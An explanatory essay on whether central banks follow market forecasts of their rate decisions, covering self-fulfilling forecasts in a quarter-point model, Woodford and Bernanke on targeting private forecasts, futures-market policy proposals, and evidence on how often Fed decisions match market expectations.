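A forecaster can check whether a forecast is stable by asking whether another would have fitted the recorded outcomes better. Whether it is optimal depends on outcomes that never occurred, which is why *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) calls optimality "inherently a counterfactual statement". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data people see while using one give them no reason to doubt it.

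When the forecast is a single probability scored by squared error, "performatively stable" and "self-consistent" mean the same thing. Such a forecast is honest but need not be accurate. In one of Perdomo's examples, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who alternates between 50% and slightly more is right on average, but has a squared error of about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Forecasting 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.01.

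### A choice between no change and a quarter point

To apply this to a rate decision, suppose the bank can only leave its rate alone or raise it by 25 basis points. Let ω now be the change the economy needs, in basis points, and p the market's probability of a rise. The market's average expectation is then 25p. Under the surprise-weight model, the bank compares two losses:

raise: (1 − α)(25 − ω)² + α(25 − 25p)²

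hold: (1 − α)ω² + α(25p)²

Subtracting the second from the first and simplifying, we find that the bank raises when

ω > 12.5 − 12.5 · (α/(1 − α)) · (2p − 1)

A bank that doesn't care about surprises (α = 0) raises rates whenever the economy needs an increase of more than 12.5 basis points, half of the available 25-point move. If the bank does care about surprises (α > 0), a market probability of a raise above 50% lowers that threshold, and a probability below 50% increases it.

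Suppose α is 0.4, which is an illustration and not an estimate of any central bank's behavior. If the market gives a rise a 98% chance, the threshold falls to 4.5 basis points. Suppose also that the economy needs a rise of only 5 basis points. Raising by 25 gives a loss of about 240, nearly all of it from overshooting what the economy needs. Holding gives a larger loss, about 255, nearly all of it from the surprise, so the bank raises its rate by 25.

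Investors do not know ω exactly. They may be unsure about late news or how officials will interpret it. Suppose that, to them, ω is normally distributed around 12.5, so the decision is as close as it can be. The next table gives the actual chance of a rise for several market forecasts when the standard deviation of ω is 4 basis points and when it is 10.

| Market's probability of a rise | Bank raises if ω exceeds | Actual chance, standard deviation 4 | Actual chance, standard deviation 10 |
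|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20.5 | 2% | 21% |
| 25% | 16.7 | 15% | 34% |
| 50% | 12.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 8.3 | 85% | 66% |
| 98% | 4.5 | 98% | 79% |

With a standard deviation of 4, the only self-consistent forecasts are about 2%, 50% and 98%. Two opposite forecasts of the same decision can therefore both come true, in the sense that whichever one the market adopts will be correct. In the same economy, if ω is between 4.5 and 20.5, as it is about 95% of the time, the bank raises under the high forecast and holds under the low one. With a standard deviation of 10, only 50% is self-consistent.

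This result depends on the bank moving its rate in quarter-point steps. If the bank could choose any rate, the only self-consistent forecast would be the average of what the economy needs, as in the original model. When the bank must either move a quarter point or not move at all, a small change in expectations can shift the rate by the full quarter point.

### Which of the three forecasts would last?

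All three forecasts are performatively stable, but 50% would not last long in a market. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 and a few purchases push the price up to 55%. The actual chance of a rise becomes 58%, so traders who understand the bank have a reason to buy. At a price of 58% the chance is 63%, and if the price keeps rising to match the chance, it reaches 71%, 81%, 90% and eventually about 98%. A small fall from 50% would send the price to 2% in the same way. The forecasts at 2% and 98% are also stable in the everyday sense, because the price returns to them after a small disturbance.

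With a standard deviation of 10, the 50% forecast is stable in this sense too. A price of 55% gives a chance of only 53%, so traders sell and the price falls back toward 50%. The two cases differ in how strongly the actual chance responds to the forecast. Near 50%, an extra percentage point in the price adds about 1.7 points to the chance in the first case and about 0.7 in the second. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Applied to a single probability scored by squared error, their result is that if the chance always moves by less than the forecast does, there is exactly one stable forecast, and repeatedly updating on the outcomes leads to it.

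Palacio-Vera similarly distinguishes two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, as in a bank run, while "hermits" do the opposite, as when drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy. A group of almost all trackers can fulfil whatever public forecast it believes, even if nobody could have predicted its behaviour privately. Whether a public forecast can be correct then depends mainly on whether the group believes the forecaster. A central bank that dislikes surprising investors is a kind of tracker, although the investors it follows are themselves trying to predict the bank.

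### Why good calibration does not settle the question

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a natural test of market forecasts, but it cannot show whether the forecasts influenced the decisions.

Suppose the bank holds 100 meetings, with α = 0.4 and a standard deviation of 4. The economy needs a rise of 12.5 basis points on average at every meeting. For no economic reason, the market puts the chance of a rise at 98% before the first 50 meetings and at 2% before the other 50. The bank raises rates at about 49 of the first 50 and one of the second 50. A second bank ignores the market. The economy needs a rise of 20.5 basis points on average at its first 50 meetings and 4.5 at the other 50, and investors know this. They also forecast 98% and then 2%, and this bank also raises rates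 about 49 times in the first half and once in the second. Both records show the same excellent calibration, but the market's forecast determined the outcome at nearly all of the first bank's meetings and none of the second's.

Perdomo makes the general point that someone who sees only the forecasts and the outcomes might conclude that the forecasting system has no influence on events and is "just a great predictor".

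An expert who studied the first bank's economy but ignored the market would forecast a 50% chance of a rate rise before every meeting. These forecasts would be calibrated, since the bank raises rates half the time, but their expected squared error would be 0.25 at each meeting, compared with about 0.02 for someone who knew nothing about the economy and copied the market price.

Feedback might instead appear as bias in the forecasts, if forecasters allow for it but are unsure how strong it is. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies a forecaster who wants to be accurate and knows that a policymaker will act on the forecast. The best forecast is unbiased if the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker reacts, but is generally biased if the reaction is uncertain. Individual traders have less reason to allow for feedback, because each usually takes the market price as given.

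### What if the surprise weight is small?

The value of 0.4 is high enough to make the example dramatic, but a real central bank may care much less about surprises. When the decision is as close as possible, three self-consistent forecasts exist only if the standard deviation of ω is below about 10 · α/(1 − α) basis points. This limit is 6.6 basis points when α = 0.4 and 1.1 when α = 0.1. Investors probably couldn't know what the committee thinks the economy needs precisely enough to meet the lower limit.

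Even with α = 0.4, opposite forecasts can both be self-consistent only if the decision is very close. If the standard deviation is 4, the average need must be within about 1.7 basis points of 12.5. If the economy clearly needs a rise, a forecast of no change will be wrong. Most rate decisions are probably not this close by the time the committee meets, so cases where either forecast could come true should be rare.

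A forecast can influence a decision even when two opposite forecasts could not both come true. With α = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 4, if the decision is as close as possible, moving the market's forecast probability of a rise from 0% to 100% raises the actual chance from 36% to 64%. If the average need is 22.5 basis points, the same change raises the chance only from 98.4% to 99.8%. The effect is largest in close decisions, which are also the hardest to forecast from economic data.

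The feedback also magnifies the effect of ordinary news. In the earlier case with α = 0.4 and a standard deviation of 10, only one forecast is self-consistent. A report that raises the average need from 12.5 to 13.5 basis points would move the chance of a rise from 50% to 54% if the bank ignored the market. Because the bank cares about surprises, the self-consistent forecast goes from 50% to 61%.

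Central banks often depart from what markets expected months earlier. The Bank of England's published forecasts of inflation and output assume a path for future interest rates, called the conditioning path, which the Bank takes from market expectations. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) compares these paths with the rates the Bank later set and finds them poor predictors. In 2010 and 2011 markets expected the Bank to raise rates, but it did not, and more recently they repeatedly expected lower rates than the Bank set. This is good evidence that market forecasts are not self-fulfilling over a year or two. It is weaker evidence about α, which concerns the expectations investors hold just before the decision. Investors who were wrong a year ahead may have corrected their forecasts by then, so the Bank could have ignored their earlier expectations and still avoided surprising them.

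### What if officials know that the market is watching them?

Officials know that investors are trying to guess what they will do. One might expect this knowledge to keep them from following the forecasts, since a committee could disregard a 98% forecast based only on guesses about its own behaviour.

But in the model, the bank and the market already understand each other. Even if officials know that the 98% chance investors give a rise contains no information about the economy, investors have still arranged their portfolios for a rise, and a hold would impose losses on them.

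Stein and Sunderam find a related circle in their model of gradual rate changes, where investors also understand the central bank's motives. When investors expect the bank to move more gradually, long-term rates react more strongly to each step. This makes the bank even more reluctant to take a large step, which confirms the expectation. For some parameter values, the same bank could therefore end up changing rates either more or less gradually. Some of these outcomes are better for everyone than others, but the bank cannot leave a worse one just by recognising it.

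Early guidance is still a remedy. In the example with three self-consistent forecasts, a credible speech a month before the meeting could move the market from 2% to 98%, or from 98% to 2%. This works only if the committee knows what it wants by then. If members are still undecided when the blackout period begins, investors have to guess, and in a close decision their guess may determine the vote.

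## What goes wrong when a central bank takes advice from prices that already anticipate its decision?

A central bank might follow the market even if it did not mind surprising anyone, because investors may know things about the economy that its staff do not. Suppose the staff think the policy rate should be 4.00%, while futures prices imply 3.80%. A bank that gives the two numbers equal weight would set 3.90%.

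This looks like the surprise-weight rule with α at 0.5, but the bank has a different reason for it. If the bank learned that a large fund had pushed the price down for its own reasons, it would stop treating the price as information and set 4.00%. A bank that wanted to avoid surprises might still set less than 4.00%, because other investors could have arranged their portfolios around the new price.

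### A price that repeats the bank's own view

A futures price is a forecast of the decision, which is not the same as an estimate of the rate the economy needs. Let b be the bank's own estimate of that rate, x the rate the market expects, and w the weight the bank gives the market. The bank sets

r = (1 − w)b + wx

If officials have announced b and w is below 1, the only self-consistent forecast is x = b, by the same algebra as in the surprise-weight model. This forecast doesn't depend on what investors think about the economy. They may all believe that 3.80% would be the right rate, but if the bank has said it favours 4.00%, a trader who bets on 3.80% will lose money, so the futures price goes to 4.00%. A bank that takes this price as independent advice will conclude that investors agree with it.

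The price is more useful if the bank has not disclosed b, because investors then have to estimate it. The bank's view depends on the economy, so they will use what they know about the economy. If w is 1, the bank does whatever the market expects, and any forecast is self-consistent.

Bernanke (2004), in *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices*, said that the Fed watches the market's policy expectations, but not necessarily to meet them. He remarked in passing that a strategy of meeting them "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors". He wanted to use the expectations to check the Fed's communication. If investors expect a different path for rates than officials do, the committee may have explained itself badly, or investors may have understood it and not believed it. Prices can reveal such a problem even if investors know less about the economy than the Fed does.

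Prices also show how investors think the Fed will respond to news. On April 2, 2004, the government reported far more new jobs than investors had expected, and the policy rate implied by futures rose at every horizon through 2008. The report was public, so the Fed learned nothing more about jobs from the price change, but it could see how much investors expected the report to affect policy.

To learn about inflation, Bernanke looked at the difference between the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds, which is a rough guide to the inflation that investors expect. Investors demand extra yield on ordinary bonds for bearing inflation risk, which raises the measure. Bernanke put this extra yield at between 35 and 100 basis points for bonds maturing in five to ten years. Inflation-protected bonds are also harder to trade, which lowers the measure. But even a perfect measure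 of expected inflation would be hard for a central bank to use, because investors already allow for what the bank will do about inflation.

### Good indicators that look useless

Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, studied this problem after several Fed officials had proposed adjusting policy in response to commodity prices and other market signals. Economists were testing whether these indicators had forecast past inflation. Woodford argued that a central bank cannot determine from such tests which indicators to follow.

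In Woodford's simplest example, the gap between inflation and its target is

π = s + u + ε

where s is inflationary pressure that an indicator reveals today, u is the effect of policy, and ε is news that nobody can forecast. A bank that sees s should set u = −s. Inflation then depends only on ε, and a statistician who compares past values of s with later inflation will find no relationship between them. The indicator looks useless because the bank has been using it correctly. If the bank took the statistician's advice and ignored s, inflation would start to vary with it again.

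The opposite mistake is to trust an indicator because it forecast inflation well while the bank was ignoring it. Woodford thought this mistake most dangerous for indicators that depend on investors' expectations. For example, commodity prices may rise because traders expect general inflation. If traders come to believe that the bank will respond to commodity prices and stop the inflation, they have less reason to bid those prices up, and the bank loses its warning.

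### Why success would remove the signal

Now suppose the bank cannot see s, but a private forecaster can and publishes an inflation forecast f, again measured from the target. The bank sets u = −λf, where λ is the strength of its response. An accurate forecast must include the effect of this response, so f = s − λf, which gives f = s/(1 + λ). The next table shows the results when the pressure s is 2 percentage points.

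| Bank's response to each point of forecast (λ) | Published forecast | Inflation removed by policy | Inflation left over | Response that would have removed all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 99 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 100 |

When λ is 1, the forecaster publishes 1.00, and the bank can work out that each point of forecast stands for two points of pressure, so it should double its response. But once it does, the forecaster publishes 0.67, and each point of forecast stands for three points of pressure. The response the bank needs is always one more than the response the forecaster expects, so at least one side will always want to change its rule.

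The bank could get close to its target, but not hit it exactly, by choosing a very large λ. Woodford found this unattractive because it gives the forecaster extreme power over the economy. With λ at 99, a forecast that was wrong by 0.1 points would lead the bank to push inflation off course by 9.9 points. If the bank took its forecast from bond prices, a change in the risk premium could have the same effect.

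Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, studied a fuller model, in which prices adjust slowly and both demand and supply face shocks. They found that there is typically no equilibrium when a central bank follows a strict policy of adjusting to keep private inflation forecasts equal to its target.

In Woodford's example, the inflation target is 2%. If the policy worked, private forecasts would always be 2%, so the bank could not use them to detect inflationary pressure. It would not know when to act, and inflation would rise and fall with the pressure. Forecasters who could see the pressure would then stop forecasting 2%, which contradicts the assumption that the policy worked. A bank can come close to the strict policy, but Bernanke and Woodford found that doing so is likely to have undesirable effects.

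This is consistent with the earlier result that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever people react smoothly. For every value of λ in the table, there is exactly one correct forecast. But the bank would not want to keep any value of λ once it understood what the forecast meant.

### Forecasts that justify themselves

Bernanke and Woodford also found that policies based on private forecasts are especially prone to indeterminacy, meaning that several outcomes are each consistent with what everyone expects. Woodford's earlier paper gives a deliberately absurd example. Treasury bill yields have helped forecast inflation, so a central bank might raise its policy rate whenever bill yields are high. But bill yields rise when the bank raises its rate, so under this rule each increase would require another.

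One proposal is for a central bank to treat long-term bond yields as information about inflation and raise its policy rate whenever they rise. Woodford cites the economist Marvin Goodfriend as saying that the Fed had done this. If yields rise for no good reason and the bank raises its rate in response, investors may expect the higher rate to last. That expectation keeps yields high, which seems to justify keeping the rate high, so the investors' forecast causes the bank's decision.

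Woodford worked out a fuller version in which the bank controls the money supply and wants to offset changes in the public's demand for money that it cannot observe. High money demand pushes short-term interest rates above longer-term ones, so the bank creates money whenever it sees this pattern.

Suppose investors then start to expect a burst of inflation that will gradually fade, only because others expect it. Interest rates rise with expected inflation, and because investors think rates will come down again, short-term rates rise above longer-term ones. The bank mistakes this for high money demand and creates more money, which causes the inflation that investors expected.

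In this model, such episodes are possible only if the bank responds strongly enough. With the values in Woodford's illustration, the response has to exceed 4, and he set it at 10. A response just below 4 would prevent them but leave about 60% of the price movements that the bank wanted to remove. Responding to output works better. Unusually high or low output is a direct effect of the change in money demand, so expectations cannot fulfil themselves in this way however strongly the bank responds. Woodford concluded that central banks should look for indicators of the causes of inflation rather than of what people expect inflation to be.

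### What private forecasts can still do

Bernanke and Woodford thought private forecasts could contain useful information, but that a central bank ultimately has to rely on a structural model, an explicit account of how the economy works and how policy affects it. If the bank in Woodford's example can see s for itself, it can set u = −s, and private forecasts will stay at the target because policy is right. This involves no contradiction, because the bank doesn't need the forecasts to find out what to do.

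Private forecasters can also supply some of the inputs to the bank's model, as Bernanke and Woodford allow in passages that Woolsey (2011) quotes and discusses in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*. The bank could take private estimates of coming shocks and of the economy's productive capacity, and work out for itself what they imply for policy. It might also have to comment publicly when private inflation forecasts differ from its own.

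In the example, the bank should ask the forecaster for s rather than f. A forecast that inflation will be two points too high if policy stays as it is gives the bank what it needs, and this number does not shrink when the bank acts on it. But nobody can check the forecast directly, because once the bank has changed policy, we never observe what inflation would have been otherwise.

Woolsey's main criticism is that Bernanke and Woodford treat all forecasters as having the same correct model and information. If that were so, the bank could just hire one of them. In practice forecasters disagree and nobody has the true model, so Woolsey argues that the bank should adjust its policy somewhat even in response to private forecasts it thinks are wrong. Research by the economist Athanasios Orphanides gives this some support. In a model where everyone already understands the economy, policymakers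 learn nothing from private inflation expectations that they could not work out from economic data, but those expectations do contain useful information if people are still learning how the economy works.

### Letting a futures market set policy

Some economists would go much further and let investors steer policy directly. Dowd (1995), in *A Rule to Stabilize the Price Level*, proposed that the central bank fix the price of a futures contract tied to a price index. Sumner (2013), in *A Market-Driven Nominal GDP Targeting Regime*, proposed doing the same with a contract tied to nominal GDP, the value of the economy's output unadjusted for inflation.

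The most obvious way to use such a contract leads to what economists call the circularity problem. Suppose the bank wants nominal GDP to grow by 3.65% a year, and promises to tighten policy when the futures price implies faster growth and ease when it implies slower growth. Investors who trust this promise will never pay more than the target price, because they expect the bank to bring growth back down. So the price stays at the target, the bank sees no reason to act, and nominal GDP growth can drift away from 3.65%.

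In Sumner's main design, the Fed fixes the price of a contract and responds to how much investors trade. It offers to buy or sell unlimited contracts at $1.0365, and a year later each one pays $1 plus the year's growth in nominal GDP. If nominal GDP has grown by 5%, the contract pays $1.05 and a buyer gains 1.35 cents. For each dollar of contracts that investors buy, the Fed might sell $1,000 of bonds, which reduces the money supply, and it does the reverse when they sell. Investors who expect growth above 3.65% therefore tighten policy by buying contracts, and they stop buying when they expect growth of 3.65%.

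The circularity problem is weaker here, but it doesn't disappear. Cowen (1997), in *Should Central Banks Target CPI Futures?*, pointed out that trades that correct policy also remove the profit from trading. Suppose the bank fixes the contract price at 100, investors expect its final value to be 98, and a trade costs a dollar. Investors may sell until they expect a value of 99, then stop because the gain would only cover the cost of the trade. The bank misses its target by 1 and also loses money to the traders. Woolsey (2013), in *Index Futures Targeting the Circularity Problem*, accepted that under a mechanical rule everyone could know that policy was off target without anyone having a reason to correct it.

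Sumner replied that the Fed could subsidise trading, for example by paying high interest on the deposits that traders have to put up. He added that investors disagree, which gives them a reason to trade even when the average forecast is on target. If nobody trades, he argued, investors must expect any error to be too small to be worth trading on. On Econlib, he compared the contracts to highway guardrails, which are useful even if no car ever touches them. These replies suggest that the remaining errors would be small, which might be acceptable since central banks also make errors.

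The delay between a policy change and its effect on prices is a more serious difficulty. In Cowen's example, an inflation contract expires at the end of September and pays according to prices at the end of August. If policy takes six months to affect prices, the bank can't influence what the contract pays after the beginning of March. Investors who later see that inflation will be low can sell the bank unlimited contracts at the fixed price, and the bank could go bankrupt. It could protect itself by closing the market at the start of February. But then it would have a month to change policy after investors had placed their bets, so they would have to guess what it would do.

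Woolsey prefers a version that leaves the bank free to set policy, provided it keeps buying and selling contracts at the target price. A bank that ignored investors who turned out to be right would lose money. This version avoids the circularity problem because the bank does not have to wait for trades before acting, but the market no longer sets policy by itself.

Sumner's other solution is to ask investors about the policy rate directly. In an auction, they would say how many contracts they wanted to buy or sell at $1.0365 for each rate the Fed might set. If most want to buy at a rate of 2.00%, they think that rate would produce too much growth, and if most want to sell at 2.50%, they think it would produce too little. If purchases and sales balance at 2.25%, the Fed sets that rate and cancels the orders for all others.

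Investors in this auction do not have to guess the decision, because each bid applies to only one rate. Sumner said in Cato Unbound (2009) that Bernanke and Woodford had themselves suggested using markets to find which policy setting would hit the target. Their objection therefore applies to forecasts of inflation or growth that already allow for the bank's response, rather than to every use of markets. Since the market would make the decision under this auction, it would make little sense to ask whether the Fed followed the market's forecast of that decision.

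### How guidance makes prices less informative

A central bank that sets policy in the ordinary way faces a milder form of the problem if it tries both to guide investors and to learn from them. Morris and Shin argued in *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices* (2005) that the better a bank is at shaping investors' beliefs, the more it will see "merely its own reflection" in market prices.

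In their model, each investor has some private information, hears a public announcement, and wants to be close both to the truth and to what other investors do. Suppose the right rate for the economy is 3.80% but the bank announces an estimate of 4.00%, and the announcement is as reliable as each investor's private information. If investors care only about the truth, they give the announcement and their own information equal weight. Their private errors cancel out, and the market average is 3.90%. If they care as much about matching one another as about the truth, they give the announcement two-thirds of the weight, because they know that everyone else has heard it. The average is then 3.93%, closer to the bank's mistaken estimate.

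A bank that knew these weights could work back from 3.93% to the correct 3.80%. But a real price also contains a risk premium, and the calculation magnifies it. A premium of 2 basis points becomes an error of 4 basis points if private information has half the weight in the price, and 6 if it has a third.

Improving the bank's forecasts can make the problem worse. Better forecasts inform investors, but they also lead investors to rely less on their private information, so the bank learns less from prices. If the announcement were four times as precise as each investor's information, investors who cared equally about the truth and about matching one another would give their private information only a ninth of the weight. The same 2-point premium would then cause an error of 18 points.

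Morris and Shin's most striking evidence is from 1979, when the Fed began to emphasise the growth of the money stock, on which it already published weekly figures. In the three years after the change, the variance of movements in the three-month Treasury bill yield around the weekly announcements was more than thirty times as large as in the two years before. Investors reacted to the figures because the Fed did, which shows how strongly a central bank's attention can affect prices. It does not prove that prices became less informative, since investors who want to predict policy ought to watch what the Fed watches.

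They also cite studies of countries with formal inflation targets, including Britain and Sweden, where long-run inflation expectations hardly responded to recent inflation. Morris and Shin argue that a central bank gets no warning from expectations that never move. But Woodford's first example suggests that steady expectations could also be a sign of success, since a bank that offsets every pressure it sees should produce them. Morris and Shin called their argument "conjectural and speculative", because it is hard to measure whether a bank's information has become worse.

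Bernanke claimed that clear communication brings investors' expectations closer to the central bank's and makes prices more efficient. Morris and Shin agree that it brings expectations closer, but partly for that reason they doubt that it makes prices more efficient. Warsh makes a version of their argument when he complains that market prices reflect the Fed's own words. Bank regulators who take guidance from bond prices face a similar difficulty.

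### Forecasts that assume the market's path

The Bank of England now takes its conditioning path, the future interest rates its forecasts assume, from the market, but until August 2004 it assumed that its rate would stay constant. *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* (Woodford, 2007) illustrates the problem with that assumption. In February 2004 the Bank forecast that if it held its rate at 4%, inflation would reach the 2% target after two years and then keep rising, which was itself a reason to expect the Bank to raise the rate. Investors did expect a rise, and on the path they expected, inflation would still be around 2% after three years. The European Central Bank also bases its projections on market rates, while the central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand publish forecasts of their own policy rates.

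A central bank that bases its inflation forecast on the market's expected path for interest rates can show that it disagrees with investors without announcing a path of its own. Suppose its target is 2%, and it forecasts that inflation will be 1.6% in two years if rates follow the market's path. It evidently thinks that path is too high. If a path one percentage point lower would add 0.4 points to inflation, it thinks the market's path is too high by about a point. Investors who understand the signal will expect lower rates, so the bank will have changed the market's forecast instead of following it, and its next inflation forecast should be closer to 2%.

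Woodford objects that the market supplies only one path. If that path misses the target, the forecast does not show which other path the bank would prefer. For example, either a small cut now or a larger cut next year might bring inflation back to 2%.

An on-target forecast is similarly ambiguous. Several policy paths might give 2% inflation after two years, some with higher unemployment on the way. If the bank treats an on-target forecast as a sign that policy is right, it could accept whichever of these paths investors expected. The market's forecast would then influence policy even though the bank did not mind surprising investors.

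Publishing the bank's own path removes much of this ambiguity, because investors can compare it with the path they expect. By 2007 Norway's central bank was choosing a path that would bring inflation close to its target in the medium term, with a reasonable balance in the meantime between inflation and the use of the economy's capacity. It presented this path as a forecast, not a commitment. But a detailed path also gives investors more to copy, and Morris and Shin's argument implies that the bank may then learn less from market prices.

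In 2024 Bernanke reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at the Bank's request. He advised it to give less prominence to the central forecast based on the market's path for interest rates, to publish alternative scenarios, and to drop the fan charts it used to show uncertainty. He deferred the question of whether the Bank should publish its own rate path. The Bank has since added scenarios to its reports, and in November 2025 it began publishing a short statement from each member of its rate-setting committee.

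A scenario can show how the Bank would respond if, for example, wages grew faster than it expects. Investors then learn about its reaction function but not which rate it will set. They still have to judge how fast wages will grow, so their forecast of the policy rate can contain information that the Bank does not have.

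## How often do decisions match the market's forecast, and does the forecast cause the match?

Investors' forecasts of Fed decisions are now almost always right in the last days before a meeting. On December 8, 2025, futures prices implied a cut of 23 basis points, or a 92% chance of a quarter-point cut, and two days later the Fed cut by 25 basis points. According to State Street's *An unprecedented Fed pass* (2025), the Fed had never, since 1994, left its rate unchanged when investors had priced in so large a move in either direction. This comparison leaves out meetings at which the Fed moved when investors expected a hold, or moved by a different amount than they expected.

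*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), by a Fed economist and two academics, gives a fuller record for recent years. It compares the Fed's decisions since 2022 with probabilities from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. On the day before each meeting, the outcome that traders thought most likely was always the one the Fed chose. The probabilities come from differences between the prices of contracts, each of which pays one dollar if the top of the Fed's target range ends up above a stated level. If "above 4.00%" costs 40 cents and "above 4.25%" costs 22 cents, traders see an 18% chance of a range of 4.00–4.25%.

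That perfect record is impressive, but it covers only about 30 meetings. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time would have about a 4% chance of getting 30 in a row right.

Futures prices missed by one basis point on average, and Diercks and colleagues found Kalshi's advantage statistically significant. That advantage depends on the September 2024 meeting, when investors disagreed about whether the Fed would cut by 25 or 50 basis points and Kalshi traders leaned toward the 50 that the Fed chose. The scoring also helps Kalshi because it uses the outcome its traders consider most likely, which can be exactly right, while a futures price averages the possible outcomes and is exactly right only if traders are certain. The average of Kalshi's probabilities also missed by one basis point. About five months before a meeting, Kalshi's forecasts were roughly as accurate as those in the New York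 Fed's survey.

Surprises are more common in other countries and earlier periods. *The Overdelivery Premium* (Ehrmann and Hubert, 2026) compares decisions in 14 advanced economies from 1997 to 2023 with surveys of economists that Bloomberg ran shortly before each meeting. About 62% of the decisions matched the survey. In 18% of cases the central bank moved further than economists expected, and in 20% it did not move as far. Most of the misses were small.

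### Holds are easier to predict than changes

The overall match rate depends heavily on how often the central bank leaves rates unchanged. Poole, Rasche and Thornton (2002), in *Market Anticipations of Monetary Policy Actions*, studied 62 Fed decisions from March 1994 to May 2001, including four changes made between scheduled meetings. They read the *Wall Street Journal* from the days before each decision. They counted a hold as anticipated if the paper reported a consensus for it, and a change as anticipated if analysts clearly expected the right amount, which usually meant that more than three-quarters of those surveyed did.

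By this standard, investors anticipated 44 of the 62 decisions, or 71%. They anticipated 34 of the 38 holds but only 10 of the 24 changes. Someone who always forecast "no change" would have been right 61% of the time. All four changes made between meetings were surprises. Poole and colleagues concluded that investors may foresee the direction and size of the next change without predicting its timing.

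### How the Fed became easier to predict

Kuttner used the one-day movement in futures prices to separate the expected and unexpected parts of each of the 42 changes in the Fed's target between June 1989 and February 2000. In Kuttner's figures, the unexpected part of the 24 changes up to September 1992 averaged about 15 basis points, ignoring direction, or 52% of the average change. For the 18 changes from February 1994 onward, it averaged 8 basis points, or 25% of the average change.

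The split between the expected and surprise parts of a change seems to measure what it should. Treasury yields hardly reacted to the expected part, because investors had already allowed for it, but a surprise of 100 basis points moved the yield on one-year bills by about 73 basis points on the same day.

Investors also began to anticipate changes further ahead. In *Anticipations of Monetary Policy in Financial Markets*, Lange, Sack and Whitesell (2001) examined how well the yield on three-month Treasury bills predicted the federal funds rate over the next three months. The yield accounted for less than 10% of the variation in later changes in the rate between 1983 and early 1989, and more than 70% from February 1994 to October 2000. They also compared the yields on six-month and three-month bills, which gives more weight to changes four to six months ahead. That comparison had no predictive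 value before 1994 but accounted for 26% of the variation afterwards.

Two changes in the Fed's behaviour probably contributed to the improvement. It had begun to make longer runs of rate changes in the same direction, so past changes were a better guide to future ones. It had also become more open. Before February 1994 it did not announce changes in its target, and investors had to work them out from its dealings in the money market. Lange and colleagues found that the longer runs explained only part of the improvement, and thought openness may account for much of the rest. Each period they studied lasted less than seven years, so a few unusual episodes could have influenced the results.

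Surprises would also have shrunk if the Fed had come to dislike them more. In the surprise-weight model, the bank makes only a fraction 1 − α of the response that late news warrants, and this partial response is the surprise. If late news was as important after 1994 as before, a rise in α from 0 to 0.46 would account for the whole fall in Kuttner's average. But α could also have stayed at 0 if the Fed had started telling investors, before each meeting, roughly half of what they used to learn on the day.

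### Why a good forecast record cannot show influence

If investors forecast as well as anyone could, we can't find α by comparing forecasts with decisions statistically. Only late news n then makes their forecast x wrong, and the bank's decision is r = x + (1 − α)n. Nobody can predict n, so it is unrelated to x. If we plot many decisions against the forecasts, the points will therefore lie around a line with a slope of 1, meaning that a forecast one basis point higher goes with a decision one basis point higher on average. The slope is 1 whether the bank ignores the market entirely (α = 0) or cares a great deal about surprises. A larger α brings the points closer to the line, but so does less late news.

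Kalshi's prices before the Fed's July 2025 meeting show how a forecast can match a decision without influencing it. The implied chance of a cut rose to 25% after investors took remarks by two Fed governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, as support for lower rates. Then the government reported stronger employment than investors had expected, and the chance of no change rose above 90%. The Fed left its rate unchanged, with Waller and Bowman voting for a cut. Traders had responded to officials' remarks and public data, and there is no sign that their forecast influenced the committee.

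Market forecasts respond consistently to economic data. Diercks and colleagues found that when annual inflation comes in 0.1 percentage points above economists' forecasts, the policy rate that Kalshi traders expect rises by 3 to 4 basis points that day. Officials see the same inflation report, so their decision could match the market's forecast without being caused by it.

### Surprises that investors could have predicted

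Investors' remaining errors are not entirely random. *The Predictability of Global Monetary Policy Surprises* (Cotton, 2025) covers about 1,800 surprises from nine central banks, including the Fed, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England, between 1996 and 2024. Each surprise is measured by how much interest rates with maturities of up to one year moved around an announcement, so it includes what investors learned about later decisions as well as the one just made.

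Central banks tended to tighten more than investors expected when rates were rising around the world, and to ease more than expected when rates were falling. During the financial crisis of 2008–09, the nine banks cut rates by an average of 364 basis points, and the surprises totalled an average of 28 basis points of extra easing per bank. In 2022–23 they raised rates by an average of 394 basis points, with 17 basis points of surprise tightening. Investors had therefore anticipated most of each cycle by the time of the announcements, but they repeatedly underestimated it by a small amount.

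The best predictor of a surprise was the recent change in short-term interest rates across all nine economies. When these rates had risen by one percentage point in the 15 days before a meeting, the surprise was about 12 basis points higher. Changes that large are rare, and a more ordinary rise of 20 basis points goes with a surprise about 2.4 basis points higher. If that whole difference concerned the immediate decision, the market's probability of a quarter-point rise would be about 10 percentage points too low. The relationship is statistically strong but accounts for only about 3% of the variation in surprises, so a forecaster who used it would still be wrong about most of them.

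Investors may make this mistake because they understand the economic news but underestimate how strongly central banks will respond to it, or because they give the news itself too little weight. Cotton distinguished between these explanations using a test devised by the economist Karthik Sastry, based on what happens to economic forecasts after the decision.

Suppose the news is good and the central bank raises its rate by more than investors expected. If investors understood the news but misjudged how the bank would respond to it, they will wrongly conclude that the bank has favourable private information and raise their economic forecasts too far, then have to lower them as more data arrive. If they instead gave the news too little weight, later data will keep confirming it, and they will keep raising their forecasts.

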